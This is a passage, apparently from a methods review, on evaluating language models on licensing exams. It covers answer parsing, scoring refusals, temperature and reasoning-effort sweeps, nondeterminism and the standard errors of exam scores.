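A test with thousands of replies needs a parser, software that finds the answer in each one. The simplest kind takes the first capital letter from A to D that stands alone. Suppose a model replies to the contract question, "A lease of under a year needs no writing, so the answer is D." The parser reads the first word and records A. Taking the last letter would fix this case but would wrongly record A for "The answer is D, not A."

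Gupta, Singhania and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy*, looked for a letter after "Answer:" or "Result:". That rule works only if the model keeps to the format, and it would miss "The correct option is D". A two-stage method is more flexible. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, software first tries a series of patterns, and then GPT-4o mini reads the question and the reply and returns a letter. The second model can also make mistakes, so somebody should check a sample by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a check of 500 replies, in which the parser extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with false positives at 0.9%.

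Parsers fail more often on some models and tests than on others. According to *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), one set of patterns found no answer in 2.6% of the replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MMLU, but in 25.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Larger models are affected too. In *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test based on a linguistics olympiad, better parsing of the same replies raised a Claude Opus score from 61.0 to 75.1. That test requires long lists of answers in a fixed layout, so parsing errors should affect an exam with one-letter answers much less.

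Parsers can misread amounts of money. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a widely available parser that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German reply of "6.000", meaning six thousand, becomes 6. On the CPA questions that ask for an amount, a correct answer of $6,000 written this way would count as wrong.

Free-text answers need a judge. Lasik and colleagues turned some Polish exam questions into open ones and used a language model to mark the answers. On 743 of these questions, medical experts accepted 220 answers and the model accepted 270. When an answer's wording resembled the official one, the model tended to miss clinical errors and made-up terms that the experts penalised.

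### When there is no answer

Some replies contain no usable answer, which can happen when the model runs out of tokens, repeats itself endlessly or gives two conflicting answers. In the *Medmarks* tests, one model hit the limit of about 32,000 tokens 13% of the time. Models also tended to write more on questions they got wrong, so a tight limit cuts off replies to hard questions more often than replies to easy ones.

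This makes the choice of denominator important. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions and gets 54 right. It scores 54% on the whole exam but 60% on the questions it attempted. Gupta and colleagues define accuracy over attempted questions, and found that lower temperatures made models more likely to choose none of the options. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* also leaves out unreadable replies, on the grounds that they reflect failures of the model and not of the parser. On an exam, that is a reason to count them as wrong, since a candidate who writes two contradictory answers gets no credit. Hanna and Feng report accuracy both over all questions and over scorable replies only.

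Errors caused by a fault in the researcher's own software don't reflect the model's ability. OpenAI found that a bug had cut replies short on two high-school mathematics competitions, fixed it and ran both exams again. Rerunning the whole exam is fairer than retrying only the failures, which would give the model a second chance at selected questions.

After its tests had finished, OpenAI found another mismatch, this time in how it extracted the model's answers, and did not rerun the affected exams. For most GPT-4 exams, its software took the letter directly from the model's explanation. For the other GPT-4 exams and all the GPT-3.5 ones, it fed the explanation back to the model and asked for a letter in a separate step. OpenAI thought the effect was minimal, and it probably was. Still, on many of these exams, the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers were extracted differently, which could account for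 some of the difference in their scores.

Refusals are the hardest case to score fairly. When a statistics question depended on a missing graph, text-only models often replied that they could not determine the answer. That reply is reasonable but earns no marks on an exam, where a human candidate would guess. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent such replies by telling the model that it "may not remain silent". In *ABCD* (2026), the software picks a random option for the model, so on a four-option exam a quarter of the missing answers are scored as correct on average.

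For an exam with no penalty for guessing, the clearest approach is to tell the model to choose an option, then count any remaining refusals as wrong and report how many there were. If the exam deducts marks for wrong answers, blanks and wrong answers need separate counts. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) deals with this by scoring four open models under the Spanish residency exam's rules.

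## Varying temperature and other settings

After choosing a prompt, researchers choose how the software samples the model's reply. They vary temperature most often, and some papers recommend a best value for a particular exam. On the bar exam, though, changing the temperature has made almost no difference to the average score. Users can no longer change it on several of the strongest current models.

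### The temperature formula

At each step of a reply, the model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, written z. Software then converts the logits into probabilities. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, give the standard formula, which for token i is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature and exp is the exponential function. The sum runs over all tokens and makes the probabilities add up to 1, so each token's probability is proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest logit.

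Readers can calculate the effect of a change in temperature from the probabilities at a temperature of 1, without knowing the logits. For a logit z, exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T, so raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to total 100% gives the probabilities at temperature T. At a temperature of 0.5, this means squaring each probability before rescaling. Suppose a model answers with a single letter and, at a temperature of 1, gives the four options probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The squares are 0.25, 0.09, 0.0225 and 0.0025, which total 0.365, and dividing each by that total gives about 68%, 25%, 6% and 1%.

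| Option | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest | 100% | 68% | 50% | 38% |
| Second | 0% | 25% | 30% | 29% |
| Third | 0% | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Fourth | 0% | 1% | 5% | 12% |

Lowering the temperature helps when the right answer is already the model's most likely option and hurts when it is the second most likely. On a whole exam, the two effects can nearly cancel. Take 100 questions with these probabilities, and suppose the right answer is the most likely option on 40 and the second most likely on the other 60. The expected score is 38 at a temperature of 1, 42 at 0.5 and 40 at zero. Going from 1 to zero adds only two points, even though the model now always gets the first 40 questions right and the other 60 wrong.

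The table applies directly only when the reply is a single letter. If the model reasons first, the software applies the formula to every token of the reasoning, and the chance of each final letter depends on all the paths the reasoning could take. A low temperature keeps the model close to its most likely line of argument, which may not be a good one.

### The GPT-3.5 bar exam sweep

Bommarito and Katz put GPT-3.5 through 107 runs of their practice bar exam. They tried seven styles of prompt, which asked for:

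1. one letter
2. one letter with an explanation
3. a best answer and a backup
4. a best answer and a backup, with an explanation
5. a best answer and a backup, followed by a second prompt to choose between those two
6. a ranking of all four options
7. a ranking of the top three

Many of the prompt styles gave similar results, but asking the model to rank its top three answers worked substantially better. The researchers could only speculate about why. They used that prompt in 41 of the 107 runs while varying the sampling settings. They also fine-tuned six versions of the model on 200 practice questions, and all six did worse than the original.

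The sweep covered four parameters:

- Temperature. The paper lists five values between 0 and 1, but the 41 runs with the best prompt used only 0, 0.5 and 1.
- Top-p, at 0.75 and 1. The software keeps the likeliest tokens until their combined probability reaches p and discards the rest. With options at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top-p of 0.75 keeps the first two and rescales them to 62.5% and 37.5%. A top-p of 1 keeps everything.
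- Best-of, at 1, 2 and 4. OpenAI's server writes this many replies and returns the one with the highest log probability per token. The server has no answer key, so "best" means likeliest, not correct. With a best-of of 2, the likeliest option in the example wins if it comes up in either draw, which raises its chance from 50% to 75%.
- Maximum tokens, at 16 or 32 without an explanation and between 128 and 1,024 with one. This caps the length of the reply and leaves the probabilities alone.

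A lower temperature, a lower top-p and a higher best-of all favour the model's most likely reply, so varying all three largely repeats the same test.

| Temperature | Runs | First choice correct | Correct answer in first two | Correct answer in first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 49.86% | 71.77% | 89.00% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 50.19% | 71.05% | 88.20% |
| 1 | 18 | 49.79% | 70.65% | 86.95% |

The first-choice averages differ by 0.4 points, which is less than one question on a 200-question exam. The best-of setting made little difference either, with averages of 49.51%, 50.27% and 50.20% at settings of 1, 2 and 4. The share of questions with the correct answer among the first three choices fell by two points, so temperature may have had a small effect on the lower-ranked choices.

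The online repository for *GPT Takes the Bar* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022) groups the 41 runs into 16 combinations of temperature, top-p and best-of. Four of them use a temperature of zero, at which the model should always give its most likely answer, so top-p and best-of should change nothing. Yet the four averages range from 49.3% to 50.7%. This difference of about three questions is larger than the gap between the averages for different temperatures.

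The highest and lowest of the 16 averages both come from a temperature of 1. The highest, 51.2%, had a top-p of 0.75 and a best-of of 2. The lowest, 48.0%, had a top-p of 1 and a best-of of 1, which left the randomness unrestricted. This combination also did worst on the first two choices and on the first three. With only three runs, the low scores could be due to chance, but one would expect randomness to do the most harm at these settings. The effect is hard to see in the average for each temperature because the other 15 runs at a temperature of 1 had a lower top-p, a higher best-of or both.

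The flat averages have two possible explanations. GPT-3.5 may have put nearly all its probability on one letter for most questions, so that changing the temperature rarely changed the answer. Or the gains on some questions may have cancelled the losses on others, as in the invented exam above. Counting how many answers changed between runs could distinguish the two, since the averages are consistent with both.

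### The same test on GPT-4

The GPT-4 bar study used temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 with two prompts and ran each combination three times, for 18 runs. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez added temperatures of 0.25 and 0.7 and ran each of the ten combinations five times. These 50 runs averaged 75.6%, compared with 75.7% in the original study. The 95% confidence interval for the new average, 74.7% to 76.4%, lies inside the original one, 74.2% to 77.1%.

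Martínez tested for an effect of temperature with a mixed-effects logistic regression, which treats each answer as right or wrong and estimates the log-odds of a right answer, log(p / (1 − p)), as a sum of terms. Three terms represented the effects of the temperature, the prompt, and whether the answer came from the original study or the repeat. Two more accounted for the difficulty of the question and of its subject, because the large differences between easy and hard questions could otherwise hide a small effect of temperature.

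He found no significant effect of temperature (p > 0.1) or of which study an answer came from (p = 0.883). Each temperature had ten runs in the repeat, so a temperature effect of about a point could have gone undetected. But the results do rule out an effect large enough to turn a fail into a comfortable pass.

### Two studies that name a best temperature

Other researchers have found that temperature matters a lot. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the US Fundamentals of Engineering Exam*, Pursnani, Sermet and Demir (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 134 practice questions for the environmental version of the exam, which US engineers must pass before they can be fully licensed.

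| Temperature | Correct rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.75 | 59% |
| 1 | 56% |

The study concluded that temperature "plays a significant role" and that 0.75 was the most suitable value for this exam. The gap between 47% and 59% is about 16 questions. But the study reports one score for each temperature and mentions no repeat runs, so readers can't tell how much the score at 0.5 would have changed on a second run.

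Chance could explain the whole pattern. If every answer were an independent random draw with the same odds at every temperature, five scores would differ by at least this much about one time in three. That calculation overstates how much scores vary by chance, because a model gives the same answer to many questions every time. The order of the scores is a better reason to doubt that temperature caused the differences. The score falls as temperature rises from 0 to 0.5, jumps by 12 points at 0.75 and then falls again, and it is hard to see why a moderate amount of randomness would hurt the model when both less and more do not. A second run at 0.5 and at 0.75 would have needed only 268 more replies and might have shown whether the difference was real.

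Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, recommend a temperature of 0.3. They tested models on the preliminary paper of the exam for European patent attorneys, where each question has four statements to mark as true or false. At 0.3, the two strongest models in their temperature experiment, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had their highest F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of "true" answers that were right with the share of true statements that the model found.)

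The temperature experiment repeatedly asked one randomly chosen question. That question had four statements, so one different answer changed the correct rate by 25 percentage points. Repeating the question gives a better estimate of how the models handle it, but very little information about the rest of the exam. The main experiments covered 480 statements at a temperature of 1, so the researchers never tried a temperature of 0.3 on the full set.

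Their evidence on consistency is more convincing, though it comes from the same question. They measured how often a model repeated its own most common answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, this was 100% at a temperature of 0.3 and 88% at 0.5, where the model gave at least five different patterns of true and false. This drop is expected, since more randomness should make answers less consistent. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time also scores 100%, so this measure can't show which temperature is most accurate.

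### How temperature affects a single question

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, November 2026) helps to explain why one question can have a clear best temperature while a whole exam has none. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz measured how often a model solves a question at each temperature. They tested four models with public weights, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS 20B, on questions about programming, mathematics and what characters in a story believe. For each question they typically drew 1,500 replies at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. Martínez, by comparison, asked each question ten times at each temperature.

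For nearly every question, the success rate peaked at a single temperature, in one of two patterns. In the first, the model always solved the question at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose. In the second, it never solved the question at zero, improved as the temperature rose to some best value, and then got worse. The model always or never solved a question at zero because, with other sources of randomness removed, its reply at that setting is always the same. Success falls at very high temperatures because the model picks tokens almost at random and rarely produces a usable answer.

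The single-letter example at the start of this section shows both patterns. If the most likely option is correct, the success rate falls steadily from 100% as temperature rises. If the second most likely option is correct, the success rate rises from 0% at temperature 0 to 25% at 0.5 and 30% at 1, then falls to 29% at 2.

Orly and colleagues also found some fairly easy questions that the model gets wrong at temperature zero but usually gets right with a very small amount of randomness. A test run only at zero counts these as failures. As questions get harder, the range of temperatures that work well slowly narrows, and the best temperature varies from one question to another.

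A year earlier, Wu and colleagues had seen the same contrast between individual questions and averages. They drew 1,024 replies per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2, and one reply per question at zero. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was nearly identical across temperatures on all five test sets, but some hard questions seemed solvable only at certain temperatures. The model solved one competition math problem twice in 1,024 tries at 0.7 and never at 0.9. Even that difference could have arisen by chance, because if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a set of 1,024 tries would contain no correct answer about one time in seven.

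Both papers mainly study tasks in which a question counts as solved if any one of many replies is correct. This is useful when software can check the answers, for instance by running a program. On that measure, Wu and colleagues found that spreading the attempts over many temperatures scored 7.3 points higher on average than making 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.6. Orly and colleagues found that a single temperature, tuned to the number of attempts, gives most of the benefit. Neither gain carries over to an exam score, because an exam candidate gives one answer per question and has no checker.

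Neither study tested a licensing exam, but they help explain the bar results, since an exam mixes questions with different best temperatures. They also suggest that, although 0.3 may well be the best temperature for the one patent question, another question could easily have given 0 or 1.

### Which current models still accept a temperature

Researchers often can't repeat these sweeps on the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", so developers can't set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but a temperature sweep measures them with reasoning turned off.

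Anthropic has also restricted these settings in some of its models. In the 2026 forum post *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asked how to get nearly repeatable output now that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected any temperature other than the default. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for accessing many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 also returns an error. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* adds that users can't turn off the model's reasoning.

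Some models accept a temperature setting but ignore it, without returning an error message. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens) are ignored when users reach that model through OpenRouter. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach, citing Google's documentation, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the same three parameters. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0 for Gemini 3 models.

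If a model ignores the temperature parameter, a researcher could test five temperatures, get five slightly different scores and report the highest-scoring temperature as the best, even though all five runs used the same setting. Researchers can first check the documentation for the exact model and the service that carries the request. They can then send one open-ended prompt 20 times at the lowest temperature and 20 times at the highest. If the replies vary just as much at both, the parameter probably has no effect.

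Researchers can still set the temperature of models they run themselves, because they control the sampling software. These include all the models that Orly and colleagues used.

### Sweeping reasoning effort instead

When a model's temperature is fixed, reasoning effort is the natural setting to vary. GPT-6.1 Sol has five effort levels, from "low" to "max", with "medium" as the default. Anthropic tells developers to use the effort parameter to control how deeply Claude Fable 5.1 thinks. The equivalent for Gemini 3 is the thinking level, which Google says controls the maximum depth of reasoning.

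Researchers vary temperature mostly to check that a score doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice, whereas effort is supposed to change the score, because the model does more work at higher levels. In Ku's tests on the law school admission exam, turning reasoning off lowered GPT-5's score by about three points from nearly 99%. The difference could be larger on an exam where the model has more room to improve. An effort sweep therefore produces a series of scores, each with its own cost, and readers need to see the whole series.

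The amount of reasoning at each level varies. Anthropic describes effort on Claude Fable 5 as "a separate output-level control, not a thinking budget", and the model determines how much to reason on each request. Google calls its levels relative allowances. "High" may therefore involve very different amounts of reasoning on a Claude model and a GPT model, or on two models from the same company. Recording the tokens each run uses gives a fairer basis for comparison, because one model may score two points more than another at the same named level while writing three times as much.

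Default levels differ even within one company. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the default is high for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 but medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

An effort sweep on an exam could go like this:

1. Choose at least three levels, including the default and the highest one the budget allows.
2. Set the limit on output length high enough for the highest level. Otherwise long replies get cut off, and more effort can appear to lower the score.
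3. Run the whole exam several times at each level, with the same prompt and questions.
4. For each level, report the average correct rate, the tokens used, the cost and the number of replies without an answer.

The repeated runs in step 3 matter more than they did with older models. Researchers could get nearly repeatable answers from GPT-4 by setting the temperature to zero. With a model whose temperature users can't change, every score depends partly on chance, and researchers can detect this only by repeating the run.

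### Laying out the grid

To run a grid, evaluators list the values to try for each setting and test every combination. Two prompts, three effort levels and five runs of each combination make 30 runs, or 6,000 replies on a 200-question exam. Bommarito and Katz list seven prompts, five temperatures, two values of top-p and three of best-of, which would make 210 combinations in a full grid. Running each combination three times would have taken 630 runs, but they did 107.

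Changing one setting at a time saves money but misses effects that appear only when settings are combined. The lowest score in the GPT-3.5 sweep came from a high temperature with no filtering by top-p or best-of, and varying the temperature with a filter left on would have missed it. It is usually better to drop settings that have nearly the same effect, such as top-p when temperature is already in the grid, and test every combination of the rest.

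Some combinations of temperature and reasoning effort aren't available. GPT-6.1 Terra accepts a temperature only when reasoning effort is "none", and it has five other effort levels. A grid with three temperatures therefore has eight settings, three without reasoning and five with it, instead of eighteen.

Each combination of settings should get the same number of runs. The GPT-3.5 sweep had 18 runs at a temperature of 0.5 but only five at zero, and none of those five had best-of set to 4. The averages for the two temperatures therefore come from different mixtures of the other settings. This probably did little harm because the averages were so close, but if they had been further apart, it would be unclear which setting was responsible.

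The order of the runs also matters. If all the low-effort runs take place on Monday and all the high-effort runs on Friday, a change to the company's servers on Wednesday will look like an effect of effort. Alternating the settings avoids this. Before seeing any scores, researchers should also write down the grid of settings and choose which setting will supply the main result, since picking the highest score afterwards makes the model look better than it is.

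### Fixing the model version

All of this assumes that the model stays the same from the first run to the last, which its name doesn't guarantee. The name "gpt-5.6" is an alias that OpenAI routes to GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company can later point an alias at a different model. A dated name is safer. OpenAI lists August 2024 and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o, so "GPT-4o" alone in a paper could refer to either. Companies also withdraw models. OpenAI announced that "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" would shut down on August 10, 2026. Researchers should check for a shutdown date before starting a long sweep, and keep every reply so that others can examine the results after the model is withdrawn. Bommarito and Katz logged the full prompt and response for every run, including OpenAI's identifier for each request.

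The same version of a model can score differently on different platforms. Khera and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B through Amazon's cloud service and on their own server, and it marked 50% of the patent exam statements correctly on the first and 55% on the second. They attribute the gap mainly to how the two systems handle long prompts. But the cloud version received ten questions per prompt and the local version received one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the platform from that of the prompt. Both scores were also close to what guessing would give. To isolate the platform's effect, they would have needed to send both systems the same prompts, several times each.

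## Repeating runs and calculating the uncertainty

A model that scores 72% on a practice exam with a 70% pass mark might fail on a second attempt. If it retakes the same exam form, its score can change only because of run-to-run variation, meaning differences between runs with the same model, questions and settings. A different form adds question-sampling error, because any form contains only some of the questions that examiners could have asked. It can therefore be nearly certain that a model would pass the same form again but quite uncertain whether it would pass a different one.

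The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinction. Its *New Report*, which announced the publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test and generalized accuracy as performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Claims that a model passed a licensing exam are usually about how well it would answer similar questions, not just the 200 it was tested on. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an exception: a driving knowledge test whose questions are all public, where the aim is to know those specific questions. Yet some studies repeat a test several times and report only how much the runs differed. A score of "75% ± 0.5" may therefore leave out the uncertainty that comes from testing on only a sample of questions.

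### The standard error

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score it estimates. Let p be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, which varies by question. The exam has n questions, and the model answers each one K times.

1. A single answer scores 1 or 0, and its variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50%, and zero for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong.
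2. Averaging K independent answers to the same question divides that variance by K.
3. Drawing different questions would also change the values of p. This adds the variance of p across questions.
4. The exam score is an average over n questions, which divides the total by n.

The result is:

SE² = [variance of p across questions + mean of p(1 − p)/K] / n

The first term drops out when we predict another attempt at the same form, because the questions stay the same. For the average of K runs, that leaves SE² = [mean of p(1 − p)/K] / n.

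Extra runs reduce only the variance that comes from randomness in the model's answers, not the variance that comes from the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through an example in which p, the probability that the model answers a given question correctly, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of p is then 1/12 and the mean of p(1 − p) is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four runs by half and six runs by five ninths. No number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

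With a single run, the two terms add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average correct rate, so one run is enough to calculate a standard error for new questions. For example, the best model scored 94.8% in a single run of the 839 Spanish health questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. A single run can't show how much of that error comes from the questions and how much from the model's inconsistency.

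### The uncertainty in GPT-3.5's bar score

The practice bar exam in the GPT-3.5 study had 209 questions. Several combinations of temperature and best-of had six runs each, which gave 1,254 answers per combination. In the accompanying notebook, Bommarito and Katz give the average score for each of these combinations a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. This equals √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,254), which treats every answer as independent.

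If GPT-3.5 had answered each question the same way every time, the five extra runs would have added no information. Every p would be 0 or 1, the variance of p would be 0.25, and the standard error for new questions would be √(0.25 / 209), or 3.5 points, regardless of the number of runs.

The figure of 1.4 points is right for new questions only if GPT-3.5 had the same 50% chance on every question. It did not, since it got 63% of the evidence questions right and 35% of those on criminal law. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much its chance varied between questions. Twelve of the settings had three runs each, and their average scores have a standard deviation of 0.75 points. If every answer had been an independent coin toss, the standard deviation would have been about 2 points. Real differences between the settings would have widened the spread, so GPT-3.5 was probably at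 least as consistent as this suggests. The estimate implies a mean p(1 − p) of about 0.036, where p is the chance of a correct answer to a given question, and a variance in p across questions of about 0.214.

| Assumption about GPT-3.5's answers | Standard error for the same questions | Standard error for new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer is a coin toss | 1.4 points | 1.4 points |
| Rough estimate from the published averages | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
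| The same answer every time | 0 points | 3.5 points |

In the middle row, which is the most realistic, the notebook's 1.4 is nearly three times what it should be for the same questions and less than half what it should be for new ones.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same double error. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times with each of two prompts, and an automatic judge tested every program. Pooling all the runs gave intervals that were typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set. The models were mostly consistent, solving a problem in all five runs or in none 80% of the time on average. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval for new problems by only 14%. These results come from one kind of task at a temperature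 of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably leave more variation for repetition to average out.

Predicting the score on one new form adds a second source of error. The 3.2 points are the uncertainty in the study's estimate of GPT-3.5's average on questions of this kind, but the new form is also a sample, with its own error of about 3.5 points for a single run. The combined error is √(3.2² + 3.5²), or about 4.7 points. Real forms probably vary less than this, because examiners cover the same subjects in similar proportions each time.

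### Variation at temperature zero

Repeated runs at a temperature of zero should be identical, but they often differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the main cause to how servers handle many users at once.

Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 does the same. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 plus 8 rounds to 1,240. A language model's calculations include an enormous number of sums rounded this way.

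A server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software may divide up the calculations differently for different batch sizes. A user who sends the same question twice can therefore get slightly different probabilities. This usually doesn't change the output, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

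To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The replies, each 1,000 tokens long, came in 80 versions. All were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 replies were identical.

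The fix makes the model slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version in SGLang, a program for running models. That version can also reproduce replies at temperatures above zero by fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws. These options help researchers who run a model themselves, but according to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most companies' APIs either don't let users fix the seed or don't keep results identical when their systems change.

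*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on exam-style questions. Five models, now old, each answered 282 multiple-choice professional accounting questions ten times, with a temperature of zero, a fixed seed and five worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Same choice in all ten runs | Correct in all ten runs | Median correct rate | Correct at least once |
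|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.1% | 48.9% | 50.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.0% | 44.0% | 45.4% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.5% | 55.3% | 67.2% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 66.7% | 57.8% | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.4% | 13.1% | 39.0% | 67.0% |

GPT-4o was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo but changed its answer between runs on a third of the questions. Longer replies were less consistent across the study's eight tasks, which makes sense because every extra token is another chance to diverge. Some of the apparent changes may come from the parser, which Atil and colleagues acknowledge was partly hard-coded. When they ran the small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its results were the same each time.

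Even where a temperature of zero makes answers repeatable, it is a poor way to reduce the standard error. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right, at a temperature of 1, is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below a half becomes 0. This removes the run-to-run variation, which more runs could have averaged away, but it triples the variance across questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can't reduce that variance.

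For models that answer with a single letter and no reasoning, a better method is to score each question by the probability the model gives to the correct letter. This removes run-to-run variation without changing the temperature. Reasoning models still need repeated runs, because their final letter depends on the reasoning generated in each run.

### How often the model gets the same question right

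An average score can stay steady while individual answers change. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues, 2025) reports this for Japan's 2023 licensing exam for registered dietitians. The researchers tested ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and three modes of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4. The exam has 200 questions with five options each, and they left out the 12 that had figures. To measure consistency, they chose 30 questions, three at random from each of ten subjects, and asked each one ten times in separate sessions.

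Depending on the chatbot, only 10% to 30% of the 30 questions got a correct answer in every session. Bing's "Precise" mode had the highest overall score, 66.2%, against a usual pass mark of 60%, but it answered only 10% of the questions correctly all ten times. That percentage is imprecise because it represents only three questions, and it seems inconsistent with the paper's description elsewhere of this mode as relatively stable.

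The researchers also calculated the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all ten agree and 2.32 when they are spread evenly over the five options. It averaged 0.84 for Bing-Precise, about the same as for a model that chose one option 73% of the time and another 27% of the time. ChatGPT was more consistent, at 0.68, but scored only 42.8%, which means that much of its consistency came from repeating wrong answers.

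This inconsistency matters a good deal to a student who relies on a single answer, but it has much less effect on whether the model passes, because gains and losses on different questions largely cancel out. If the 188 answers in a run vary independently, a model that averages 66.2% has a run-to-run standard deviation of at most 3.5 points. The pass mark is 6.2 points below that average, so the model would pass this form in at least 96% of runs.

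Newer models can show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times, because users can't set its temperature. Its success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases varied between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

When a language model also grades the answers, as it might for bar essays, the grading varies too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports scores from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of a 95-task test in which a model both wrote the marking points and applied them. Researchers can find out how much of such a spread comes from the grader by having it mark the same set of answers several times.

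### Questions that share a case

The formula assumes that the exam draws its questions independently. Many exams attach several questions to one case, and a model that misreads the case may miss them all. Similarly, the 480 patent exam statements that Khera and colleagues used come from only 120 questions.

If m questions share each case and results on the same case have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The same formula applies to statements within a question, where four statements with a correlation of 0.2 would make the standard error about 26% larger. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another.

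*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large the effect can be in a set of school mathematics problems where each template produces many variants. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. The effect should be smaller on a licensing exam, because questions that share a case differ more from one another than variants of a template do.

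Licensing exams specify how much of each subject a form contains, which removes some of the variation that random sampling would produce. When Qiu drew mathematics problems and let the mix of subjects and difficulty vary, the usual intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. Holding the mix constant raised this to 99%.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Two models that take the same exam face the same hard and easy questions. Wang gives the example of a model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's. The second may have had easier questions. If both had taken the same exam, easier questions could not explain the ten-point gap, so it would be stronger evidence that the second model is better.

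The variance of the difference between models A and B is:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions, and subtracting it makes the error smaller. In practice, only the questions on which the models disagree matter. Suppose A gets 150 of 200 questions right and B gets 140. Treated as two separate samples, the five-point gap has a standard error of 4.5 points and could easily be due to chance. If the models disagree on only 20 questions, with A alone right on 15 and B alone right on 5, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and chance is an unlikely explanation. If they disagree on 60 questions, split 35 to 25, it is 3.9 points and the same gap is inconclusive. Readers can't tell these cases apart when a paper gives only the two totals.

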